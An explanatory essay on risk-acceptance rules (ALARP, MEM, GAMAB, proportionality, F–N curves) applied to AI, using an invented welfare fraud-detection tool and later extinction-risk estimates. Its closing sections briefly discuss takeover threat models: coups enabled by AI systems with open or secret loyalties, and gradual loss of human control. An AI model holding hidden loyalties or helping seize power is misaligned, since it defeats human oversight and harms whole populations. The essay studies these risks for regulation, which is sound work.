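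People tolerate a court's mistakes only if defendants get a hearing, can appeal, and may receive compensation after a wrongful conviction. Governments do accept some errors to save money, since they could always hire more judges to reduce them. But they cannot tell an innocent prisoner that her conviction should stand because the court's error rate is low. Even if a low error rate justifies running the court, the court still has obligations to each person it wrongs.

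The fact that errors are unavoidable is also a better defence of the agency than of the software, because people need someone to administer benefits, but not necessarily with this software.

A more philosophical reply is that a risk of a violation is not yet a violation. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson described someone who lights a gas stove, exposing a neighbour to a tiny risk of dying in an explosion. Killing the neighbour would violate his rights, but few people think that lighting the stove does. If every risk of a violation were a violation, almost everything people do would be forbidden.

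This reply weakens as the number of people grows. One claimant faces a 1.5% chance of a wrongful flag, but the agency can be practically certain that it will wrongly flag thousands of people. It cannot defend itself afterwards by saying that it only took a chance. FRA notes that courts establish violations after they happen, whereas providers and users of AI have to judge their likelihood and severity beforehand.

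In 2003, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this condition, since the people who bear its risks also get to travel.

On Hansson's test, most claimants have little to complain about, because the tool halves their risk of a wrongful flag. Members of the minority have a strong complaint, because their risk triples and the savings in staff time are unlikely to make up for it. Orwat and colleagues' argument about equal worth is also much stronger for a risk that falls on an identifiable group than for one that everybody shares. The case for a limit of zero therefore fails as a general rule, but it is right about who is wronged when an agency adds up gains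 and losses across groups.

### Proportionality and ALARP compared

FRA ends its own assessment method by checking whether the interference with rights is necessary and whether the risks of violations are "acceptable (i.e. proportionate)" given the system's benefits and the alternatives without AI. FRA therefore judges the acceptability of a risk to rights by proportionality, the test that European courts use to decide whether a limit on a right is lawful.

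Proportionality resembles ALARP. *AI Risk Assessment*, by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, treats the AI Act's banned uses as intolerable, its high and limited risks as tolerable under ALARP, and its minimal risks as broadly acceptable. But a court applying proportionality examines the use of the tool, whereas a company applying ALARP mainly considers whether to add the next safeguard.

| Step | Proportionality | ALARP |
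|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does the law permit this interference, for a legitimate aim? | No equivalent step |
| Suitability | Does the tool help to detect fraud? | Does the safeguard prevent wrongful flags? |
| Necessity | Could the agency detect fraud as well with less harm to rights? | What further safeguards are available? |
| Balancing | Is the fraud detection important enough to justify the harm? | Does the safeguard cost grossly more than the harm it prevents? |
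| Fixed limit | The essence of the right | The upper limit of tolerable risk |

MacLaren and colleagues report that South Wales Police tested live facial recognition on more than 60 occasions from 2017 and may have captured the faces of 500,000 people without their consent. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled this unlawful, partly because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to place the cameras. More accurate software would not have solved that problem, and a company could complete an ALARP analysis without noticing it. The court also held that the police had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

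**Suitability.** This step is easy to pass because the tool only has to contribute to the aim. It should still be checked because, as Orwat and colleagues point out, researchers have not fully established that automated decisions are more accurate, efficient or objective than human ones. MacLaren and colleagues describe a system in Wisconsin schools that was wrong almost three quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would drop out. Such inaccurate predictions might still help a school decide whom to offer extra lessons, but they would not justify stopping someone's income.

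**Necessity.** The welfare agency could use the tool for most claimants and leave staff to check the minority's claims. It would then wrongly flag 9,000 + 2,000 = 11,000 people, 4,000 fewer than with the tool alone, and no group would be worse off than before. If each check costs about the same, the agency would keep roughly 90% of its savings. If staff are also as good as the tool at detecting fraud, using the tool on everyone is not necessary. Sorting people by ethnic origin would create legal problems of its own, so the agency would have to give staff the types of file that the tool handles badly, such as those with foreign payslips.

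ALARP can be more demanding than necessity. Lawyers disagree about whether a less harmful method counts as an alternative if it costs more. If it doesn't count, necessity requires only improvements that cost nothing extra, while ALARP requires a company to pay for safeguards unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

Under ALARP, an agency that has adopted every reasonably practicable safeguard may use the tool if the remaining risk is below the upper limit. Proportionality adds a balancing test, which requires the agency to show that the benefits justify the remaining harm. If the tool recovers only €1 million a year while cutting off 15,000 honest people, a court could well reject it even though nobody can suggest a better safeguard.

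The tests also differ in how they treat money. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that saving public money cannot by itself justify discrimination, whereas in an ALARP calculation, cost is the usual reason for rejecting a safeguard.

Courts and ALARP analysts also differ over whether to add up small harms. In the South Wales case, the Court of Appeal considered the use of the cameras proportionate because the effect on each passer-by was slight. An ALARP analyst would have multiplied that effect by the number of people scanned, which the court declined to do. The court's approach may underestimate the harm of surveilling whole crowds, but multiplication lets small gains to many people outweigh a large loss to a few, which rights are supposed to prevent.

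### Can proportionality be calculated?

Novelli and colleagues want to make the balancing step partly numerical. They propose weighing the values that an AI system affects against the degree to which the AI Act's own restrictions interfere with those values. The result would show whether a risk category is appropriate for a particular use or imposes grossly disproportionate limits. They draw on the legal theorist Robert Alexy, whose "weight formula" compares two competing principles:

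weight = (I₁ × A₁ × E₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × E₂)

I is the seriousness of the interference with a principle, usually scored as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. A is the principle's importance in the abstract. E is the reliability of the evidence, scored as 1, ½ or ¼. If the result is above 1, the first principle should prevail.

Suppose an official uses the formula to decide whether to abandon the benefit tool, and considers equality and effective fraud control equally important in the abstract. She rates the tool's interference with the minority's equality as serious (4), on reliable evidence (1). She rates the damage that abandoning the tool would do to fraud control as moderate (2), on plausible evidence (½). The result is 4 ÷ 1 = 4, so she should abandon the tool. A colleague rates the harm to equality as moderate and the damage to fraud control as serious, both on plausible evidence.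 The colleague's result is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, which favors keeping the tool.

The formula helps the two officials see where they disagree, but it cannot settle the disagreement. The values 1, 2 and 4 are labels for ranks, like the scores in a risk matrix, and multiplying them makes the judgements look more precise than they are.

### The benefit tool under the three rules

The tool passes **GAMAB** because total wrongful flags fall from 20,000 to 15,000, with 9,000 fewer among most claimants and 4,000 more among the minority. People who build such tools sometimes reason this way. An expert who helped develop a system for detecting false complaints to the police told FRA that the system's risks to rights were very limited, because officers were biased when they judged complaints without it. Another expert disagreed because the system analyses reports written by those same officers and may disadvantage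 people who speak the language less well.

Yearly totals can also hide repeated harm to the same people. If errors were independent from year to year, a member of the minority who claimed benefits for ten years would have a 46% chance of at least one wrongful flag, compared with 18% under the old system. The errors would probably not be independent, because the same software is likely to make the same mistake about the same person every year, whereas different officials may read a file differently. Fewer people would then be wrongly flagged, but some of them would lose their payments repeatedly.

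A stricter form of GAMAB compares the two systems hazard by hazard, as EU railway law requires of a company that chooses to rely on a reference system. A regulator could treat wrongful flags in each group as a separate hazard, and the tool would then fail because the minority's rate rises from 2% to 6%.

MEM requires a background rate. Suppose pensioners have the lowest rate of wrongful accusations, at 0.5% a year. An allowance of 5% of that rate would permit the tool to wrongly flag 0.025% of claimants, or 250 people. The tool's actual rate is 60 times this limit, and the human staff's is 80 times.

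The limit is strict, but it is poorly justified because it is based on the rate at which the state already wrongs pensioners. That rate is not normal in the way a child's risk of a fatal accident is. The same problem arises with financial fraud, but it is worse here because the state's own wrongs determine how many it is allowed to commit.

The background rate is also hard to measure. Grozdanovski and De Cooman write in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* that threats to human rights differ in this respect from the physical harms that EU risk regulation usually covers. A wrongful flag can at least be counted if somebody investigates it properly, but there is no register of wrongful accusations like the register of deaths. A regulator could still adopt MEM's equal protection for each person by setting a limit of, say, 2% for every group, but it would have to defend that figure directly.

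**ALARP** requires putting a monetary value on a wrongful accusation. Suppose a second review by a human would cost €2 million a year and prevent 5,000 wrongful flags, or €400 per flag. A claimant who loses two months' payments may have to borrow money, pay late fees and spend ten hours collecting documents, even if the agency later repays her. If this harm is valued at €250, the review costs 1.6 times as much as the harm it prevents. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the review, but ALARP with a disproportion factor of 3 would require it.

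The €250 estimate leaves out the distress of being treated as a criminal, and it would be far too low for someone who loses her home. If the harm per flag were valued at €400 or more, the review would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit test.

The agency also has to consider cheaper measures, such as flagging only claims with a higher risk score. Suppose this prevents 7,000 wrongful flags but misses 500 fraudsters who each take €3,000. The cost is €1.5 million, or about €214 per wrongful flag prevented, so the agency should make this change first and then work out how many errors remain for a second review to catch. Orwat and colleagues describe choosing between the two types of error as a value judgement. Doctors usually try hardest to avoid missing a disease, while criminal courts try hardest to avoid convicting the innocent. Stopping a suspected fraudster's income is more like the criminal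 case.

ALARP does not settle who should benefit from the safeguard. If the second review prevents a third of the original errors in each group, the minority's rate falls to 4% and everyone else's to 0.67%. If the agency instead concentrates on the files that the tool handles badly, and all 5,000 corrections go to the minority, the minority's rate falls to 1% and everyone else's stays at 1%. Both options leave 10,000 wrongful flags in total, so they look equally good in a cost-benefit calculation. Only the targeted review leaves the minority better off than it was under human staff.

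### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority ran a system with some of the same faults. Over more than a decade, it wrongly pursued an estimated 26,000 parents for childcare benefit fraud and ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that officials had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee also criticised parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

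The Dutch tax authority's software rated applications for risk, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021.

Besides the biased selection, the repayment rule was itself unjust. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, even if the missing amount was small. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, when it ruled that the tax authority could recover a proportionate amount instead. A limit on wrongful flags would not have addressed this problem, because the penalty could be disproportionate even when the software had correctly flagged a mistake.

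The affair also suggests that €250 is a low value to put on a wrongful accusation. The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, which is 75 times what the second review in the invented example costs per wrongful flag prevented. Many of these parents had suffered for years, so €30,000 is too high a figure for a two-month interruption in payments, but it shows how expensive such errors can become when nobody corrects them.

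An expert on AI in employment told FRA that nobody involved in the Dutch system seemed to have considered whether it violated fundamental rights, and that they would probably have abandoned it if they had. None of the providers or users FRA interviewed in 2024 and early 2025 assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way.

### Usable rules for rights

Absolute prohibitions work for choices that a provider controls. MacLaren and colleagues cite iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected more than 200 applicants because they were women over 55 or men over 60. The company could delete that rule, so there is no reason to look for a tolerable rate of such rejections. An agency can likewise be banned from using nationality as a sign of fraud, and an inspector can check compliance by reading the list of indicators. But no agency could comply with a ban on ever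 flagging an honest person, so such a ban would be useless.

Orwat and colleagues would extend prohibitions to some uses in which errors are unavoidable. Their example is software that estimates whether someone will commit another crime, where accepting an error rate can mean accepting wrongful imprisonment. Whether a ban is the right response depends on how the authorities use the score, since human judges also make such predictions and get them wrong.

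Deleting an explicit indicator of a characteristic such as sex can leave other details in the data that reveal it. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool as its main means of selection after the tool learned from past applications to prefer men. The tool reportedly marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Regulators therefore also need to compare outcomes across groups.

The benefit tool in its original form would fail a test that no group be wrongly flagged more often than before, while the combination of software and staff would pass. But this test alone would let existing discrimination continue, because the original tool would pass if staff had already been wrongly flagging 6% of the minority. The agency should therefore also have to justify any large gap between groups, whatever the earlier rates were.

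Small groups are harder to protect in this way. Three wrongful flags among 50 people give a rate of 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%, so the agency could not tell whether the group was worse off than before. FRA's interviewees had particular difficulty with overlapping groups, such as women from a migrant background. Some also lacked the sensitive personal data needed to test for bias.

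A duty to reduce risk is useful because it applies even when a system has passed the other tests. It should cover the severity of the harm as well as the number of errors. For example, the agency could keep paying people while it investigates them. If the tool flags 5,000 real fraudsters along with the 15,000 honest claimants, paying the fraudsters €900 a month for two extra months would cost at most €9 million, or €600 for each honest person protected. That is 2.4 times the assumed harm of €250, so a factor of 3 would require the agency to continue the payments.

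Finally, everyone the agency flags needs access to a remedy, however accurate the tool is. A claimant has to know that software influenced the decision, learn the reasons, and reach an official who can reverse it. In FRA's research in Spain, a participant who had not known that the police used AI to assess complaints asked, "how am I going to know how to complain?" The official also has to look at the claimant's own circumstances. Orwat and colleagues describe a Finnish credit case in which a tribunal held that statistics about other people were an inadequate basis for judging one person's creditworthiness.

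Appeals are a poor measure of how often the tool makes errors. Suppose 10% of wrongly flagged claimants appeal in the minority, where fewer people speak the official language, and 20% appeal in the rest of the population. The agency would see 600 successful appeals from the minority (a rate of 0.6%) and 1,800 from everyone else (0.2%), when the true error rates are 6% and 1%. The appeals would miss most of the errors, and they would make the minority's error rate look three times as high as everyone else's when it is six times as high. To find the true rates, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of all flags, including uncontested ones.

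National authorities can require such checks before an agency starts using a tool. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, argues that the Act's assessment duty for public bodies is only a minimum, so member states may demand more rigorous scrutiny. Agencies have a reason to welcome this because, as Orwat and colleagues point out, an organisation that buys a certified system may still be sued under anti-discrimination or data protection law over the system's remaining risks.

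## Low-probability catastrophes

*The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, an article on Dutch flood safety, points out that a single factory accident may kill many neighbours even when each of them faces a low risk. A limit on individual risk cannot prevent this, so some regulators also limit how often large accidents may happen. They usually express this limit with an F–N curve.

### F–N curves

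An F–N curve shows how often events kill N or more people, with N on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency, F, on the vertical axis. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis represents a tenfold increase.

In Britain, HSE treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where officials studied the danger that industrial installations posed to nearby residents. Ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable after improvements.

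HSE's criterion is a single point. To extend it to accidents of other sizes, a regulator needs a line, which TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, defines as

F(N) ≤ C ÷ N^α.

C is the highest permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death, and α sets how steeply the line falls. On logarithmic axes, the line is straight with a slope of −α. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people is allowed a tenth as often. Engineers call this risk-neutral, because the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths stays the same. With a slope of −2, the larger accident is allowed only a hundredth as often, so the line is risk-averse. *Human Safety Criteria for Risk-Based Structural Design* (Sykora, Holicky and colleagues, 2018) says that a slope shallower than −1 is unacceptable because the expected losses would be infinite.

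HSE's withdrawn guidance on chemical plants uses a slope of −1, which makes C equal to 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01. The Dutch line for hazardous sites has a slope of −2 and a C of 0.001. At 50 deaths, the Dutch line allows one accident in 2.5 million years, so it is 500 times as strict as the British limit of one in 5,000 years.

Suppose a chemical plant could have three kinds of accident: a fire that kills 2 people once in 500 years, a gas leak that kills 20 once in 5,000 years, and an explosion that kills 100 once in 20,000 years.

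| Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency of N or more deaths | British line (slope −1) | Dutch line (slope −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00225 | 0.005 | 0.00025 |
| 20 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 | 0.0000025 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |

The first row includes all three accidents, because each kills at least two people. The works stays below the British line throughout, but it exceeds the Dutch line by a factor of 9 at 2 deaths and a factor of 500 at 100 deaths.

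Jongejan's (2008) thesis on Dutch safety policy, *How safe is safe enough?*, explains why a government might set such limits. A factory and its neighbours could agree on a level of risk, but a large accident also alarms people in the rest of the country, who had no say in the agreement. The Dutch line has a less principled history. Officials drew it up for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas, then applied it to refineries and other sites because politicians thought it unfeasible to adopt weaker limits than the first ones. A regulator that sets the first numerical limit for AI should expect it to spread in the same way.

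Neither country treats its line as an absolute limit. Dutch authorities may allow a site to exceed the line if they give reasons, and they must also justify accepting a risk below it. HSE's policy, according to guidance it has since withdrawn, was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

The best-known criticism of these lines is *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997), which argues that the lines can lead to unreasonable conclusions and inconsistent judgements.

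The unreasonable conclusions arise because whether a system passes depends only on the point where its curve comes closest to the line. In the slides *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj compares two systems that just meet a line with a C of 0.01 and a slope of −1.

One activity can have only a single kind of accident, so its expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year. The other touches the line at every size of accident up to 1,000 deaths, so its expected toll is 0.075 deaths a year. Both are equally acceptable under the line, although the second causes 7.5 times as many deaths a year on average.

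Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, demonstrate the inconsistency with two systems and the line 1 ÷ N:

1. The first system has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people. Since 0.1 × 10 = 1, it is exactly at the limit.
2. The second has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100. Since 0.01 × 100 = 1, it is also exactly at the limit.
3. An assessor who treats the two as one system should allow them the sum of their limits, 2 ÷ N.
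4. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year that kill 10 or more people, when the combined limit at that size is 0.2. They use only 55% of their allowance.

Two systems that each only just pass when assessed separately pass easily when assessed together, even though neither has changed. Their owner could make both 1.8 times as dangerous and they would still pass together. This is a serious weakness for AI, where the boundary of a system is hard to draw.

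Evans and Verlander would instead minimise the average harm from accidents, and a regulator may give some deaths more weight than others when calculating that average. HSE partly moved in this direction. In its now-withdrawn guidance, HSE noted that researchers had questioned using a formula to give large accidents extra weight, and it preferred to use the expected number of deaths.

Defenders of F–N lines can reply that an average does not distinguish a steady series of small accidents from one disaster. HSE accepts that the method has drawbacks but calls it helpful "in the absence of much else" if people use it sensibly. The Dutch practice of requiring reasons whether a risk falls above or below the line also makes inconsistent verdicts less harmful, because the line only starts a discussion.

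A rule can include some aversion to disasters without using a limit line. TU Delft describes a Dutch proposal to limit the expected number of deaths plus three times the standard deviation, which measures how widely the yearly toll varies. A 1 in 100 chance of one death and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 deaths both average 0.01 deaths. Adding three standard deviations gives about 0.3 for the first and 3 for the second, so the second counts as about ten times as bad.

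Høj prefers to estimate the indirect damage of a large accident, such as economic disruption, rather than use a steep slope, which implies extreme values. If preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, a slope of −2 implies that preventing an accident with 1,000 deaths is worth 7 trillion francs, while the world's yearly output is less than 100 trillion.

### A 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction

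Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's risk of death from it is 10⁻⁵ a year, which is the limit under MEM, the rule that allows a small addition to everyday mortality. In a population of 8 billion, the expected number of deaths is 80,000 a year.

Extending the British line to 8 billion deaths at a slope of −1 gives a very different limit, a yearly probability of 0.01 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or 1.25 × 10⁻¹².

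| Rule | Highest yearly probability of extinction | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| MEM's individual limit | 10⁻⁵ | 80,000 |
| British point, extended at slope −1 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| Dutch line, extended at slope −2 | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | About 10⁻¹³ |

The British figure is 8 million times as strict as MEM. They differ because MEM does not depend on whether people die separately or together, while the British line limits expected deaths from accidents of each size to 0.01 a year.

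CENELEC's withdrawn guide to EN 50126 tightened MEM's limit for large accidents, so an engineer who followed it would not have applied the 10⁻⁵ limit unchanged to extinction. If we assume, for illustration, that the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths above 100, it would be about 10⁻¹³ for extinction. MEM can therefore be made strict enough, but the resulting limit would have little basis in everyday mortality.

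Extending the British line to extinction is only an illustration, because it scales up a judgement about 50 deaths near one industrial area by a factor of 160 million. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit even a burst dam. The Dutch figure is so small that no evidence could show that a system met it. The comparison supports the more modest conclusion that anyone who wants the permitted frequency to fall at least in proportion to the number of deaths must reject MEM's limit for extinction.

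MEM's method gives a more plausible figure if the background is the natural rate of extinction. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used how long the genus *Homo* has survived to estimate that this rate is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. Five per cent of that is about 1 in 17 million, or 460 expected deaths a year. This limit is 174 times as strict as 10⁻⁵, but a regulator would still have to explain why natural extinction risk justifies adding more risk.

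### When the estimate is less reliable than the limit

Nobody can check these limits against a record of past events. Showing with 95% confidence that a yearly risk is no higher than 10⁻⁵ would require about 300,000 years without the event, by the formula Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless cars. For a limit of 1.25 × 10⁻¹², it would require 2.4 trillion years. The record is also biased, because people can only look back on a history in which they survived.

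Assessors therefore have to rely on arguments, and arguments can be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg split the probability of a catastrophe, X, into two parts, depending on whether the safety argument, A, is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

Suppose a company argues that the yearly risk is 10⁻¹², but 1 in 1,000 such arguments has a serious flaw, and the yearly risk is 10⁻⁶ when the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 10⁻⁹ to the yearly risk, a thousand times the company's figure. Making the company's calculation more precise would not help, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

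Such mistakes happen even in careful work. Ord and his co-authors cite the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they expected.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw have only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of both being flawed. If both rest on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, the second adds little.

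Dutch regulators faced a milder version of this problem with chemical plants, where risk estimates varied by orders of magnitude depending on the model and the engineer's judgement. According to the article on flood safety, the government prescribed a single model that left analysts little room for interpretation. This made results comparable between sites but not more accurate. If every AI company had to use the same model of catastrophic risk, an error in it would affect all their estimates.

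### The collider precedent

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York in 2000, physicists had to defend it against the charge that it might destroy the Earth. Some people feared that it could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

Two groups of physicists used evidence from nature to put an upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years, producing collisions similar to those in the collider, and the Moon still exists. If such collisions in space created dangerous strangelets, some would end up in stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. One group calculated a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the other group's most conservative bound was about 10⁻⁵.

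The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that these numbers sounded small only because nobody had multiplied them by the number of people at risk. With 6 billion people alive, the first bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths and the second up to 60,000. No ethics committee would approve a physics experiment expected to kill 120 bystanders. Yet the second bound, 10⁻⁵, would satisfy MEM even if all of that risk fell within a single year.

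Kent then calculated what limit would be consistent with existing radiation policy. Even on assumptions that tolerated a lot of risk and gave no value to future generations, the limit was about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, which corresponds to 6 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Kent thought there was a respectable case for a much stricter limit.

The physicists could fairly reply that their bounds were the highest risk the astronomical evidence could not exclude. They also had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets do not exist, so the true risk could be zero. Kent's criticism applies to anyone who offers the bound alone as sufficient reassurance, as some of the physicists did at first. The formula from Ord and his co-authors applies to the theoretical reasons, because a theory that rules out a disaster may be mistaken.

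Collider physicists can cite the many similar collisions that have occurred in nature as evidence of safety, but AI developers have no comparable natural record for frontier models. An AI company that claimed a risk below 10⁻⁵ would have to support the claim with theory and a few years of tests.

### How the three rules fail

**GAMAB** allows a company to offset a small chance of catastrophe with everyday improvements. Suppose an AI system for running hospitals prevents 100,000 deaths a year compared with existing systems, but adds a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that chance adds 80,000 expected deaths a year. Total expected deaths still fall by 20,000, so the system passes. Comparing hazards one at a time would prevent this, but only if an existing system poses a similar hazard at a level people have accepted.

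**MEM** fails because it limits only the risk to each person.

**ALARP** fails because the outcome depends almost entirely on a risk estimate that nobody can verify. HSE values preventing a death at about £2.26 million, so removing a 10⁻⁵ annual risk of extinction is worth £181 billion a year. With a disproportion factor of 10, a company could refuse a safeguard only if it cost more than £1.8 trillion a year. If the annual risk is 1.25 × 10⁻¹², the benefit is about £23,000 a year, and the company could refuse any safeguard that cost more than £226,000 a year. Two competent teams could easily produce risk estimates that far apart.

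The calculation also counts only people alive today. Including everyone who might otherwise be born would make the benefit of almost any safeguard so large that no cost could be grossly disproportionate to it. A company could then justify refusing a safeguard only by showing that it did not work. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* does quote guidance that decisions on gross disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go", but it gives no disproportion factor for extinction.

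All three rules also depend on people being able to correct their mistakes. Engineers can fit better brakes to a tram that turns out to be dangerous, analysts can remeasure MEM's background rate, and ALARP requires periodic reviews. After an irreversible catastrophe, there may be nobody left to do any of this, so safeguards against one have to work the first time.

### Catastrophes without deaths

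A catastrophe can also happen without killing anyone. Suppose a small group uses AI to seize control of a country of 50 million people and to run its army, police and courts, so that the citizens can never remove the group from power. If nobody died, the takeover would not appear on an F–N curve. The AI system would meet the MEM criterion, and preventing the takeover would count as almost no benefit in an ALARP calculation.

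Counting people who lose political control, rather than deaths, would only partly fix the curve. A dictatorship over 50 million people would count the same whether it fell after five years or lasted for centuries. The UN's criteria of scale, scope and remediability fit better because they treat irreversible harm as more severe. The existing rate of coups, like the existing rate of fraud, is a poor basis for deciding how much risk to allow.

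For this kind of harm, it makes more sense to restrict the conditions that would make it possible. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three such conditions for a coup: AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. An inspector can look for each without estimating the probability of a coup, although secret loyalties may be very hard to detect.

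Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose control without a coup, as AI gradually replaces them in the economy, culture and government. This process has no single event whose frequency an analyst could estimate, so a regulator would need to watch for signs that people are losing control, such as officials who can no longer overrule the AI systems they use.

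### Capability thresholds

AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead of estimating the probability of catastrophe. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons.

Capabilities are easier to test than risks. Koessler and colleagues consider them a better proxy for risk than the computation used in training, which they would use only as a first filter. But a capability threshold does not measure the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and Koessler and colleagues say it is unclear whether companies' thresholds keep risk acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues warn that emerging safety practices for frontier AI may undermine established risk management.

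California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a similar gap. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The number of people is almost the same as in HSE's criterion, but the law does not specify a tolerable frequency for such incidents, which an F–N criterion would require.

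### Numerical risk thresholds

Other industries set maximum frequencies for catastrophic failures. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. They recommend that AI companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because they consider risk estimates too unreliable to use alone.

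To illustrate the first two steps with an invented example, suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts think ten groups try such an attack each year and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI.

1. The permitted increase, divided among ten groups, is 1 in 100,000 per group.
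2. The model may therefore at most double a group's chance of success, to 2 in 100,000.
3. If safeguards keep nine of the ten groups from using the model, the one remaining group can use the whole allowance. The model may then raise its chance to 11 in 100,000.

The company can now test whether the model gives that much help. The capability threshold has a stated purpose, and the company can see the value of the safeguards. But nobody knows how many groups try each year, and if the number is 100 instead of ten, the permitted increase per group is ten times smaller.

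Koessler and colleagues argue that setting thresholds in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself later that a risk is acceptable. They also argue that it keeps the company from locking in a particular safeguard too early, since the company can switch to a better one and keep the same threshold. But they acknowledge that setting a threshold requires hard choices about how to weigh harms against benefits and how to treat uncertainty.

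### What experts estimate

Expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk vary widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. The median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction, or to a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% in September 2025. The physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues wrote the same year that a race to build AI with human-level general abilities would have a more than 90% chance of ending in humans losing control of the Earth.

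These people were answering different questions. Amodei's phrase could include disasters far less severe than extinction, and Tegmark's figure is conditional on the race happening.

Forecasters with a good record in other fields are much less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median "superforecaster" put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The institute checked the short-term forecasts in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. But forecasters' accuracy on such questions was not clearly related to their views on extinction, so the check did not show which group to trust.

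The disagreement matters less when the forecasts are compared with MEM's limit, because both exceed it. Spread evenly until 2100, a risk of 0.38% is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, five times the limit. A risk of 5% over a century is about 50 times the limit. MEM applies to one system and these forecasts cover all AI, but even the superforecasters' figure leaves no room for several companies to use a full allowance each. A risk of 1 in 10,000 over a century would be within MEM's limit but still 800,000 times the extended British line.

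The estimates also rest largely on intuition, which is a different weakness from the one Ord and his co-authors describe. A small chance of a flawed argument can swamp an estimate of 10⁻¹², but it hardly changes an estimate of 5%. The 5% is good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but poor evidence of whether a particular model is above or below a limit.

### The precautionary principle

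If nobody can estimate a risk well enough to compare it with a limit, a regulator may apply the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify inaction. The version governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference covers serious or irreversible environmental damage.

According to Haugen and Rausand, HSE would invoke the precautionary principle when two conditions hold. First, evidence or a plausible theory of cause and effect must give good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely. Second, the uncertainty must be too great for assessors to evaluate the possible outcomes with enough confidence to continue the risk assessment. Extinction from AI arguably meets both conditions. Many other imaginable disasters fail the first because nobody can explain how they would happen.

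A stronger version of the precautionary principle forbids any action that might cause a catastrophe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this can forbid every option, including doing nothing. Suppose a model could help scientists design vaccines and terrorists design a virus. Releasing it might cause a pandemic, and withholding it might leave the world without a vaccine for a natural one. The principle forbids both, so it gives no guidance.

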